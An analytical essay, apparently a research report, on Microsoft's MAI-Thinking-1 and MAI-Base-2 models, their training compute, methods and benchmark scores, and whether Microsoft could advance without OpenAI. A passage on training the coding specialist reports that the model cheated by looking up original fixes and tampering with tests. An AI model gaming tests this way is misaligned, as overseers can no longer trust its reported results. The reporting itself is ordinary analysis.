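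OpenAI's Pachocki expects that AI could set off a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He cites mathematics as a precedent. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year when it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, which then solved one long-standing problem after another. If AI research has a similar threshold, a model frozen just above it could be far more useful to Microsoft than one frozen just below it.

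The evidence so far suggests that models do much of a laboratory's work but don't yet replace it. *Moving faster than policy*, by heeki, says Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. That is a large share of the work engineers used to do, but the figure is a company's claim about its own product, and it measures only who wrote the code. People may still have chosen the experiments, noticed which results were wrong and decided what to try next.

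Tests of unaided research give much lower figures. The RSI Index, a benchmark from the model-testing company Vals AI, requires a model to carry out five tasks in language-model research and development on its own. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score, 35.0 percent, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 32.1 percent (Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026)). Five tasks are too few to draw broad conclusions about research from, and a score of 35 percent doesn't mean that a model can do 35 percent of a researcher's job. Still, a model that could build its successor by itself should score much higher.

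OpenAI's account of its own progress supports this. Its base models improved much faster in 2026 than before, and Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI credits this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. This is fairly strong evidence because OpenAI was warning about automated research at the time and had some reason to play up automation's role. But OpenAI also says that AI contributed meaningfully to designing its latest models, so automation's share of the progress could grow quickly.

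If AI were already speeding up research a great deal, progress at the frontier might also be expected to accelerate. Through August 2026, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose in roughly a straight line, even as models took over most of the coding at one leading laboratory. The newer best score of 173 is above that line, but within the range that Epoch's method predicts for the end of 2026. This is only moderate evidence against a large speedup, because research may be getting harder, in which case progress would have slowed without the models' help.

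OpenAI's research records are unlikely to be in its model's training data, so the model would not know how OpenAI made it. Microsoft would have to rediscover the methods with the model's help, and each attempt to work out a pretraining method could tie up thousands of chips for weeks.

Running research agents also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective computation as DeepSeek has in total, according to Transformer. Microsoft would have to divide its chips between running copies of the assistant and training the successor.

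The third problem is that competitors also have AI models that help with research, and theirs would keep improving. If Anthropic's best model helped to build a better one, Anthropic would use the better one for its next round of research, while Microsoft would be using the model it started with until it had built a successor. Microsoft could rent a competitor's model instead, and it already sells Anthropic's models on its cloud. But developers often forbid customers to use their models to build rival ones. Using OpenAI's weights would avoid that restriction as far as Microsoft's contract with OpenAI allowed, and Microsoft could run the model at any scale it could afford. That advantage would be greatest in the first few months after a pause, before competitors had anything much better.

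## Microsoft's superintelligence team and its first reasoning model

Even if Microsoft improved OpenAI's last model, it would eventually need a new one, which its own researchers would have to train. The best early evidence of whether they could is MAI-Thinking-1, the reasoning model Microsoft announced on 2 June 2026. Microsoft trained it from raw text into a working assistant without using OpenAI's outputs, so its laboratory has the basic skills. But the training used only about a seventieth of the computation of the largest training runs of 2025, and a Chinese model of about the same size did better on every test for which Microsoft lists scores for both. MAI-Thinking-1 gives only limited support to Premise 4, that Microsoft's own laboratory can take the next step.

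### The team and its aims

Microsoft announced its superintelligence team on 6 November 2025, nine days after the new contract with OpenAI freed the company to pursue AGI. Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, took charge of the team. Ali Farhadi, who used to run the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, later took a leading role.

Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Microsoft uses the phrase "humanist superintelligence", which Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) defines as "advanced AI capabilities designed to serve people and organizations, not to replace them". It adds that the models must stay subordinate to people and under their control. This definition sets no level of ability, only a purpose and a form of control, so a system could meet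 it without surpassing people at intellectual tasks.

When he announced the team, Suleyman described systems aimed at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, with limits on how freely they could act. A system that diagnosed illness better than any doctor would be superhuman in one field, which is a narrower aim than AGI. Microsoft has since published even more modest plans to apply its training method to more kinds of data and at larger scales, and it sells MAI-Thinking-1 partly on its low running cost. Microsoft could still be building a successor to OpenAI's models, because a specialised system usually benefits from a strong general model underneath, but the team's name is weak evidence that it is.

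Self-sufficiency matters more if OpenAI pauses, and Microsoft has followed through on it better. Microsoft AI lists self-sufficiency "across the entire stack" as one of its three principles, which covers everything from designing models around Microsoft's own chips to writing its own reinforcement-learning software. Its engineers wrote their main training software, YOLO, from scratch. They can run the finished model on Microsoft's Maia 200 chip, which by the company's own measurements generates over 40 percent more text than Nvidia's GB200 for the same power. Microsoft still trained the model on Nvidia chips and used open-source programs such as PyTorch and SGLang, but a pause at OpenAI would not interrupt its access to either.

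### The starting point: MAI-1-preview

Microsoft already had a large model of its own when it formed the team. In August 2025 it released MAI-1-preview, which it had trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The model ranked 13th for text on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer.

That was a respectable start for a company that had relied on OpenAI for its best models and whose contract then still limited the size of its own. But a high rank on LMArena can reflect a pleasant writing style as much as ability. MAI-1-preview also did not reason at length before answering, something OpenAI's models had been doing for almost a year.

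### The base model and its data

MAI-Thinking-1 is built on a base model called MAI-Base-1. According to Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the base model has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion of them for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 78 layers. In half of the layers, a router sends each token to eight of 512 small networks, called experts. A model like this can store a great deal of knowledge while needing little more computation to run than a much smaller one.

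Microsoft pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens using 8,192 GB200 chips at one site. It then trained it on another 3.55 trillion tokens in mid-training, a shorter stage with more carefully chosen text and longer documents. By the end, the model could handle 256,000 tokens at once, or about 600 pages.

Code made up 55 percent of the pretraining text, and most of it came from public projects on GitHub, the code-hosting service Microsoft owns. The rest included licensed books and journals, scientific documents, and web pages that Microsoft mostly gathered with its own crawler, starting from about 1.2 trillion pages. Microsoft evidently has enough data to train a large model without using OpenAI's data, which it may or may not have rights to.

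Microsoft may need more training data for a much larger run, at least in some subjects. The model went through Microsoft's 300 billion tokens of high-quality mathematics more than five times on average. Microsoft set a limit of eight repetitions because models learn less from each further repetition and may start to memorise the text. Ordinary web text was more plentiful, and the model saw only about half of what was available.

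### The "hill-climbing machine"

Microsoft calls its way of developing models a "hill-climbing machine". Hill climbing is a search method that consists of making a small change, keeping it if the result improves, and repeating. Microsoft applies this to the whole process of making a model, including the model's design, data, training software and reinforcement-learning tasks. The difficulty is telling whether a change helps without training a full-sized model each time.

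For pretraining, Microsoft uses what it calls a scaling ladder. Its researchers train a series of models of increasing size with the existing recipe and measure the loss of each on text that none of them was trained on. They then fit a curve of the form *L* = *A* × *C*⁻ᵅ + *E*, where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computation used, and *E* is the loss that no amount of computation would remove. *A* and *α* describe how high the curve starts and how quickly it falls.

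The researchers use this curve to measure how much a new idea helps. If a model with a new design reaches a certain loss using 10²¹ FLOP, and the curve implies that the old recipe would need 1.3 × 10²¹, the "efficiency gain" is 1.3. They repeat the comparison at several model sizes, because many ideas that help a small model do little for a large one. The fourth generation of the design had a gain of about 1.7 over the second.

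Microsoft tested a design with experts in every layer, which was 3 percent more efficient in FLOP. But the existing design reached the same loss about 18 percent sooner on Microsoft's chips, so the researchers kept it.

The ladder doesn't always predict results at full size. For an earlier generation, Microsoft compared a training mixture with extra scientific text against one with extra code. The scientific mixture gave lower loss on science problems in small experiments. Microsoft then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, using about 20 trillion tokens. Partway through, the model trained on more code overtook the other, even on science. The researchers suspected that the cause was two high-quality but repetitive sources, which helped a small model more than a large one.

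By the usual rule for estimating training compute, those two runs took about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three-quarters of what Microsoft later used to pretrain and mid-train MAI-Base-1. A model's weights don't contain the lessons learned from runs like these. OpenAI has presumably learned many more such lessons, at larger sizes, and after a pause Microsoft might have to spend its own compute relearning some of them.

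The method is good evidence that Microsoft can make steady progress, since its engineers can reuse the ladder, the tests and the software for each new model. It is weaker evidence that they can find the next big idea, because hill climbing improves an existing approach. The shift to reasoning models was a change of direction, and OpenAI made it first. Much of MAI-Thinking-1's design also follows published work by others, including Google's Gemma 3 for its attention layers and DeepSeek's method for its reinforcement learning. If OpenAI paused just before a similar change of direction, Microsoft would have to find it on its own unless another laboratory found it first.

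### Teaching the model to reason

Microsoft began reinforcement learning with a base model that had not been trained on examples of a model reasoning. For each problem, the model wrote up to 128 answers. Training favoured answers that scored above the average and discouraged those that scored below it, by an amount that depended on the distance from the average divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

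If 32 of the 128 answers are right, for example, each right answer gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A right answer therefore counts for more on a hard problem than on an easy one. Microsoft first has the model try each problem 16 times and continues only if between 1 and 12 attempts succeed, to avoid wasting chips on problems too easy or too hard to teach the model much.

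Training was often unstable because small numerical differences between the software that wrote the answers and the software that updated the weights could build up until the model collapsed. Going back to an earlier copy often didn't help, because the fault was already in the weights many steps before anyone could see it. Microsoft instead collected around a million of the model's own successful answers, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them, and resumed from there. The team could use the same method to carry progress over to a newer base model. Collapses became rarer as the software improved. An engineer who has solved problems like these would be useful in training any successor, including one that started from OpenAI's weights.

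Microsoft trained three specialist models in this way: one for science and mathematics, one for programming and using tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. To combine them, it fine-tuned a single model on their answers, then gave it a short final round of reinforcement learning. The largest reinforcement-learning job used 4,864 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, 4,096 of them only to generate answers.

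For the programming specialist, the team started with 102 million GitHub pull requests, which are proposed code changes. About 4.9 million came with tests and a description of the problem they addressed. Microsoft used an AI agent to turn these into working practice environments, and 265,617 passed all the checks. The team now has its own large supply of these environments, which are among the things OpenAI may not have to share.

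The model sometimes tried to cheat in these environments by searching the internet for the original fix, looking for it in the project's history, or tampering with the tests. Microsoft restricted internet access, deleted the later history and restored the tests before scoring. These measures were apparently enough for a model of this ability. A much more capable model would have more ways around them, and trouble with agents of that kind led OpenAI to pause.

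### How much computation Microsoft used

The rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token gives a good estimate for the base model:

6 × (35 × 10⁹ parameters) × (33.55 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The running time gives a similar figure. Microsoft AI reports that pretraining lost 51 hours to failures and slowdowns and that 90 percent of the total time was productive, which implies a run of about 510 hours, or three weeks. Each GB200 can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and Microsoft used about 20 percent of that capacity. At that rate, 8,192 chips would have performed about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations over 459 productive hours, compared with the rule's estimate of 6.3 × 10²⁴ for pretraining alone. The figures should differ somewhat because the rule omits part of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones.

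Neither figure includes reinforcement learning, for which Microsoft gives no total, or the earlier experiments. The table compares the first estimate with figures for other models. Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4, Meta published its own, and the DeepSeek-V3 figure comes from applying the same rule to the model size and token count DeepSeek disclosed.

| Model | Released | Training computation (FLOP) | Compared with MAI-Thinking-1 |
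|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Half |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | 7 × 10²⁴ | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | 3 times |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 5 times |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 70 times |

The estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but that would not change the overall conclusion. Microsoft trained its first reasoning model with less computation than OpenAI had used for GPT-4 more than three years earlier. If the largest runs continued to grow fourfold a year after October 2025, they were closer to 180 times the size of Microsoft's by June 2026.

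MAI-Thinking-1 is still far better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming, because developers have learned to get much more out of the same amount of computation. Microsoft also made the model small on purpose. It trained MAI-Base-1 on about 860 tokens per active parameter, several times as many as it uses in most of its design experiments. With the same computation, it could have trained a larger model on less text and probably reached a lower loss, but that model would have cost more to run. So the size of MAI-Thinking-1 mostly reflects what Microsoft wanted to sell and is a poor guide to the largest model it could train.

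Still, Microsoft had not shown by June 2026 that it could handle a frontier-sized training run. At the same efficiency, its 8,192 chips would need more than four years to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so it would have to spread the work over many more. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips. Using more chips also creates new problems. When Microsoft went from 4,096 to 8,192 chips and changed the model's design at the same time, the share of the chips' capacity it could use fell from 22 to 16 percent, and engineers had to work to bring it back up to 20 percent.

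### The policy against distillation

Microsoft says it did not distil any other company's model to make MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft AI concedes that distillation is faster, but argues that a model trained by imitation is harder to steer and less robust over long reinforcement learning runs. Microsoft also kept text written by language models out of the pretraining data as far as it could, and removed whole websites that contained a lot of it.

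These arguments are plausible, but Microsoft hasn't published an experiment that tests them. It could train two copies of MAI-Base-1, starting one of them on a competitor's reasoning, and compare them after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The policy also has commercial reasons, since customers may prefer a model with a clear legal history and Microsoft avoids disputes with developers that forbid such copying. The policy is recent. In 2025 Microsoft trained its version of DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's own answers.

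The policy's main drawback was the time it added. Microsoft's model had to learn to reason by trial and error, which took thousands of training steps and was interrupted by several collapses, when a few hundred thousand borrowed examples might have given it a start within days. The policy may also have reduced the model's performance somewhat, though nobody outside Microsoft can say by how much.

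In return, Microsoft got better evidence from MAI-Thinking-1's scores that its own researchers could train a reasoning model if OpenAI stopped supplying anything new. A distilled model might score well only because the model it learned from was good.

The policy doesn't make the model fully independent of other companies' work. Microsoft used a tokenizer published by OpenAI because it fitted Microsoft's existing tools, although Microsoft's own tokenizer had given somewhat better results. It used small models from the Chinese company Alibaba to find near-duplicate documents and to judge the quality of web pages about programming. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, helped mark the Microsoft model's answers in the science and mathematics tests. These outside models influenced which text MAI-Base-1 learned from and how Microsoft measured the result, but the model did not learn to imitate their answers.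 Microsoft could replace all of them fairly easily.

Language models also wrote some of the reinforcement learning tasks and scored many of the answers, and Microsoft doesn't always say which models it used. If any belonged to another company, those models' preferences could have influenced MAI-Thinking-1 through the scores, even without distillation in the usual sense.

It is harder to tell whether Microsoft used OpenAI's confidential methods. The technical report credits published research for most of the important techniques, which suggests that Microsoft didn't need OpenAI's secrets to get this far. But a company would be unlikely to describe a partner's secrets in a public document, and Microsoft has received know-how from OpenAI for years. The question mattered little for MAI-Thinking-1, because the run was well below the compute threshold in the October 2025 contract, but it could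 matter for a successor a hundred times larger.

### How good the model is

Microsoft tested its own model and took the other models' scores in the table from their developers' announcements. Those developers may have used different tools and settings, so small differences in score mean little. All scores are percentages.

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
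|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97.0 | 95.6 | 99.8 | – | – |
| AIME 2026 | 94.5 | – | – | – | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.2 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 73.5 | 79.6 | 80.8 | – | 80.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 52.8 | – | 53.4 | 57.7 | 58.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work at a command line) | 46.0 | 59.1 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 66.7 |

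AIME is an American mathematics examination for strong secondary-school students. The 2025 edition has only 30 questions, so Microsoft's 1.4-point lead over Sonnet amounts to less than half a question. The 2026 result is more informative because students sat that examination in February 2026, after Microsoft had finished collecting its web pages. The model did almost as well on it as on the 2025 edition, so it probably solved the problems rather than remembering them. But most leading models now get nearly everything right on AIME, which makes it a poor way to tell them apart.

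In the launch post, Microsoft called the model "toe-to-toe" with Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. The table supports this, because chance alone can move a score on a test of 731 tasks by almost 2 points. But Microsoft chose the programming test on which its model came closest to Opus, which was 7 points ahead on SWE-bench Verified and 19 ahead on Terminal-Bench. Microsoft points out it had not trained the model on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench, so some of that gap might close quickly.

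Both SWE-bench tests have proved unreliable. An answer counts as correct if the changed software passes automatic checks, and a badly written check can reject a good answer. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed and found such flaws in at least 59 percent of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 80 of the test's 500 tasks. Testers have since found defects in SWE-bench Pro too. Flawed tasks affect every model, so they distort comparisons less than scores, but they make a difference as small as the one between MAI-Thinking-1 and Opus even harder to interpret.

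Microsoft also paid Surge AI, a company that supplies human evaluators, to run a blind comparison on 1,276 everyday tasks in English. The evaluators preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 49 percent of cases and Sonnet in 45 percent, with the rest tied. Against Opus 4.6, Microsoft's model won 43 percent and lost 52 percent.

The win over Sonnet was narrow and came from style. The evaluators found MAI-Thinking-1 more concise and better in tone, but saw no clear difference in accuracy, completeness or how well it followed instructions. Some of the tasks came from Copilot logs, and Microsoft had also used Copilot logs to train the model's style, which may have given it a small advantage. The comparison also excluded tasks that needed outside tools or a programming environment. It is decent evidence that people would enjoy using the model, but little evidence of whether Microsoft could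 build a successor to OpenAI's best one.

The last column of the table is the most useful for that purpose. Kimi K2.6, an earlier model from Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, is about the same size as MAI-Thinking-1. It scored higher on all seven tests for which Microsoft gives figures for both models, five of which are in the table. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, as updated on 12 August 2026, nevertheless claims state-of-the-art results in mathematics, knowledge and coding "for its weight class". Microsoft's own figures from June contradict this, at least for mathematics and coding. If the accusations of distillation against Moonshot are right, some of Kimi's lead may come from a method that Microsoft refused to use.

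The base model compares better. Microsoft measured how well several base models predicted private text in four categories: code, science, mathematics, and questions and answers. MAI-Base-1 beat the base model of Kimi K2 in all four but lost in all four to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 times as many parameters. Microsoft could test only models with public weights, so the comparison excludes OpenAI's. The results suggest that Microsoft's pretraining was already close to that of the best open developers, and that it was further behind in post-training. That would help Microsoft, because post-training is usually cheaper to improve. But the tests were Microsoft's own, and its researchers had also used them to choose the training data, so the results may overstate MAI-Base-1's ability.

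Almost all of this evidence comes from Microsoft. The model launched in private preview, which made the results difficult for outsiders to check, and Microsoft opened it to the public only in August. Before release, Microsoft's own security specialists and outside contractors attacked the model to look for unsafe behaviour, and the team reduced the weaknesses they found. Their testing did not include structured tests for dangerous capabilities, which Microsoft had left out of the scope of this release.

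## MAI-Base-2 and how near Microsoft's models are to the frontier

MAI-Thinking-1 was too small to show whether Microsoft could train a frontier model. By the end of September 2026 the company had pretrained a much larger base model, MAI-Base-2. Suleyman told his staff that it was better than the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been OpenAI's best model until that month. If he is right, Premise 4 looks much stronger than it did in June. But by early December Microsoft had apparently not released a general assistant made from MAI-Base-2, and most of the new models it had released were inexpensive ones for particular jobs. By Microsoft's own figures, its best unreleased model was at least five months behind the frontier.

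### A larger training run

Microsoft AI (2026) announced MAI-Base-2 on 15 October in *Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI*. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them for each token. It is almost three times the size of MAI-Base-1 and needs a little more than twice the computation per token. Microsoft pretrained it for 38 days in August and September on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, about twice as many as before, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*.

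MAI-Base-2 is a mixture-of-experts model with experts in every layer. Microsoft had rejected that design for MAI-Base-1 because it ran slowly, although it needed slightly fewer operations. Such models run slowly partly because the experts sit on different chips and the router rarely divides the tokens evenly. If the busiest chip has 50 percent more work than the average chip, the average chip is idle a third of the time. Microsoft improved how it manages memory and divides work among the experts. As a result, the expert layers now use 35 percent of the chips' capacity, up from 24 percent, Le Monde Informatique reports.

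Microsoft also changed its optimiser, the procedure that uses the errors in each training step to adjust the model's weights, to Muon. The usual optimiser, AdamW, sets the size of the change for each weight separately. Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once and evens out the change across it, which often lets a model learn more from the same computation. Because a large model's matrices are split among many chips, Muon requires the chips to exchange more data, and Microsoft had to adapt the method to limit this.

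Microsoft didn't invent either idea. Muon had been public since 2024, and Moonshot used a version of it for Kimi K2. But Microsoft got both ideas to work on 16,000 chips, which takes the kind of skill it would need to train a successor to OpenAI's models.

### How much computation the run took

The number of chips and the length of the run give a rough estimate of the training computation. The run used 16,000 chips for 38 days, which is 608,000 chip-days, or about 5.25 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. At 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the speed assumed above for MAI-Base-1, the chips would have performed 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations if they had run at full speed the whole time.

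Real training runs achieve much less than the chips' full capacity. MAI-Base-1 used about 20 percent of that capacity and was productive 90 percent of the time, which gives 18 percent overall. MAI-Base-2 probably did better because its expert layers ran more efficiently, but the 35 percent figure describes only those layers. A plausible middle value for MAI-Base-2 is 30 percent of capacity for 90 percent of the time, or 27 percent overall.

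| Effective share of capacity | Training computation (FLOP) | Compared with MAI-Base-1 | Implied training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 3 times | 49 trillion |
| 27% | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 5 times | 74 trillion |
| 35% | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 7 times | 96 trillion |

The last column comes from dividing the computation by six FLOP for each of the 80 billion active parameters. If Microsoft kept the ratio it used for MAI-Base-1, about 860 tokens per active parameter, it trained MAI-Base-2 on 69 trillion tokens, which by the same rule would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This second estimate agrees well with the first, though it depends on a guess about the number of tokens. Both could be too low if Microsoft did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process about twice as fast.

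MAI-Base-2 probably took about as much computation to train as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, and about a fourteenth of what Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4. The Grok 4 figure includes a lot of reinforcement learning, so the gap in pretraining alone is smaller. Microsoft is still well short of the largest training runs, but much closer than it was with MAI-Thinking-1.

Microsoft may also have needed a lot more data. MAI-Base-1's 30 trillion training tokens already included its best mathematical text more than five times. With the same sources in the same proportions, a run of 70 trillion would have repeated that text about twelve times, well over Microsoft's own limit of eight. Microsoft must have found more mathematics, made mathematics a smaller share of the training data, relaxed the limit, or trained on fewer tokens than these estimates suggest.

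### What the efficiency figures mean

Microsoft reports that MAI-Base-2 is 6.3 to 12.7 times as efficient as MAI-Base-1, depending on the test. Its training run was also about five times as large, so the combined effect is equivalent to training MAI-Base-1 with roughly 30 to 65 times the computation it actually used.

That is a very large improvement for one generation. Epoch AI estimates that the field as a whole improves about sixfold a year, and Microsoft seems to have matched or beaten that in less than a year. Some of the gain came from adopting methods that other developers already used, and Microsoft can't repeat that part. Still, a merely competent laboratory would have struggled to implement so many of them so quickly.

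Microsoft also compared MAI-Base-2 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the open base model that had beaten MAI-Base-1 in June. Microsoft found that MAI-Base-2 reached similar results with 4.2 to 12.3 times fewer operations. Suleyman gave staff only the top of this range, telling them that the model used "12 times less computation than was used for DeepSeek", according to Mint, citing Business Insider. MAI-Base-2 also did better than every open-weight model Microsoft tested, including those from the Kimi, Qwen and MiMo families.

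Taken literally, his remark is probably wrong. Magic, a small AI company, says in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched DeepSeek's base model with about a fiftieth of the computation, or around half of what it took to pretrain GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so DeepSeek's model must have taken roughly 8 × 10²⁴. Microsoft therefore used about four times as much computation in total as DeepSeek. The remark makes sense only as a claim that Microsoft's recipe is more efficient, needing less computation than DeepSeek's to reach the same level, and that Microsoft then trained its model further.

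Magic's result also makes the win over DeepSeek less impressive. Magic says it then spent about $4 million on a run ten times larger and clearly beat every public base model at predicting text. Microsoft and Magic each did their own testing, on different text, so nobody can rank their models from these figures. But if a company that says it doesn't have 100,000 chips can do this for $4 million, a lead over open base models doesn't show that Microsoft has caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic.

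### The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol

Suleyman made the bolder claim at a staff meeting on the day of the announcement. According to Mint, he said Microsoft now had "a stronger pre-trained base model" than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol, and had trained it with a quarter of the computation. The OpenAI model was nicknamed "Spud" internally. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026) reports that MAI-Base-2 did better on tests of how well a model understands and predicts patterns in information.

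These tests most likely measured loss on text that neither model had seen in training. Loss is a sensible way to compare base models because it doesn't depend on whether a model follows instructions or writes politely. But the average loss per token is misleading when two models split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into 80 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 80, so they gave the passage the same probability, although the first looks better per token. A fair comparison divides the total loss by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of bytes in the passage.

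The choice of test text could also affect the result. More than half of MAI-Base-1's training text was code, and if Microsoft used a similar mixture again, a test with a lot of code would favour MAI-Base-2. Microsoft used its private test text to choose training data for MAI-Base-1. If it did so again, OpenAI's model was at a disadvantage, because nobody chose its data with Microsoft's tests in mind. Suleyman apparently did not say how large the win was, and differences like these could easily produce a small one.

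His claim is still plausible, because MAI-Base-2 is newer. If the computation needed for a given result falls sixfold each year, it falls fourfold in about nine months. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026 and must have pretrained its base model earlier. So most of the saving could come from Microsoft starting later, when everyone's methods were better. To find out whether Microsoft had overtaken OpenAI, Suleyman would have to compare MAI-Base-2 with whatever base model OpenAI was training in August and September.

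OpenAI had launched a better finished model, GPT-6 Astra, six weeks before the staff meeting, and its base models were improving unusually fast in 2026. Astra may have a newer base than Sol, in which case Suleyman was comparing Microsoft's newest base model with OpenAI's second newest or an older one.

Suleyman's figure of a quarter is also a rare clue to the size of OpenAI's training runs. If MAI-Base-2 took 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Sol's base took about 1.4 × 10²⁶, less than a third of the estimate for Grok 4, a model from a year earlier. OpenAI may therefore have been using much of its computing for reinforcement learning and experiments, and less for single pretraining runs than the growth of the largest runs would suggest. Microsoft would then have less catching up to do in pretraining. But Suleyman may have been counting something other than FLOP, such as chip-hours, and a ratio quoted in a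 speech is weak evidence of the size of a competitor's training run.

### What Microsoft must have known about OpenAI's model

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-5.6's parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*. An ordinary customer could not have made Suleyman's comparison. Measuring a base model's loss on a text requires the model's probability for every token in the text. Microsoft could have computed these probabilities from the weights, or OpenAI could have run the test and shared the results. Microsoft would also need to know how much computation OpenAI used to train the model, or the model's size and the number of training tokens.

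Suleyman told staff that Microsoft had made the comparison "privately and confidentially". According to Mint, it relied on technical information Microsoft had about OpenAI's models. This is some of the best evidence on whether Microsoft gets OpenAI's base models or only the finished assistants, which the licence terms don't settle. It suggests that Microsoft had at least some access to the base model of a current OpenAI product, which would be a much better starting point for new post-training than a finished assistant.

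Microsoft's engineers could instead have measured the finished GPT-5.6 Sol, which Microsoft serves to its own customers, and treated the result as an approximation of the base model's. Post-training usually makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, because the model learns to write like an assistant, so this shortcut would favour Microsoft's model. Suleyman described a comparison with the pretrained base, which makes the shortcut less likely, but he was speaking to employees and may have simplified.

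If Microsoft did use confidential information to judge its own model, OpenAI could argue that Microsoft had used its IP to develop MAI-Base-2. The October 2025 compute threshold might then apply, assuming it still exists. The threshold would hardly matter for MAI-Base-2, which is smaller than the largest runs of that time. But Microsoft would find it harder to argue that a much larger successor was fully independent.

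The claim is also much less reliable than the figures in the public announcement. Suleyman was speaking to people he had good reason to encourage, and outsiders learned of the claim only through Business Insider. Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI did not respond that day and does not appear to have responded publicly since. On 22 November OpenAI published the losses of its own base models, but it measured them on a sample of its own code, so they can't be compared with Microsoft's results on other text. Exame (2026) notes that the public announcement compares MAI-Base-2 only with open-weight models and doesn't show that it beats closed ones.

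### From base model to finished model

Even a correct claim about base models wouldn't show which company has the better assistant, because equally good base models could become very different products after post-training. Microsoft's own results suggest that it now trails OpenAI in post-training.

On 24 November, Microsoft described its progress in training MAI-Base-2 to reason. It was using Rocket, its reinforcement-learning software, which can run a job for weeks or months on thousands of chips and recover from hardware failures without restarting. As with MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft did not distill other companies' models. Republic World's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI* reports that MAI-Base-2 had recently passed Claude Opus 4.8 on a combined reasoning benchmark and that Microsoft expected it to pass GPT-5.6 Sol within weeks.

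After at most eleven weeks of post-training, a model whose base was supposedly better than Sol's was still behind Sol. If Suleyman is right about the base, the difference must come from what OpenAI did afterwards. Microsoft's late start explains part of it, since the model was still training and its score was still rising. But progress may slow. In its June technical report, Microsoft AI described its gains from reinforcement learning as "log-linear", meaning that each doubling of the training adds roughly the same amount to the score. If four weeks of training take a model from 50 to 55 on a test, it needs another four to reach 60 and eight more to reach 65.

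The benchmark is hard to interpret. Microsoft built it from public and private tests, choosing which to include and how to weight them. Its engineers also appear to track the score during training, so they may make choices that raise it without improving the model at other work. Anthropic had already released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 by the time Microsoft's model passed Opus 4.8.

If Microsoft's model did match Sol in December 2026, it would do so about five months after OpenAI released Sol that summer. The gap is larger on Epoch AI's index, where Sol scored about 161 and the best model in early December scored 173. That 12-point difference equals about ten months of progress at the long-run rate of 14 points a year. Both estimates probably understate how far behind Microsoft is, because they rely on its own benchmark and treat a model in training as if it were already on sale.

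Being five to ten months behind is much better than Microsoft's position in June, when a Chinese model of the same size beat MAI-Thinking-1 on every test they shared. A laboratory that close could plausibly match OpenAI's last model within a year without OpenAI's weights, but it would still have to work out how to improve on it.

### The models of November 2026

Microsoft's releases so far have had a different aim. On 17 November, at its Ignite conference, it announced seven models. The most important, MAI Code 2, is for everyday programming. Microsoft says it reaches 96 percent of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5, a leading general model, at 5 percent of the cost. Microsoft also announced a smaller version, Code 2 Flash, and an office assistant derived from it, MAI Work Flash, which writes Excel formulas and pulls information out of Teams conversations. The other four models handle images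 and sound.

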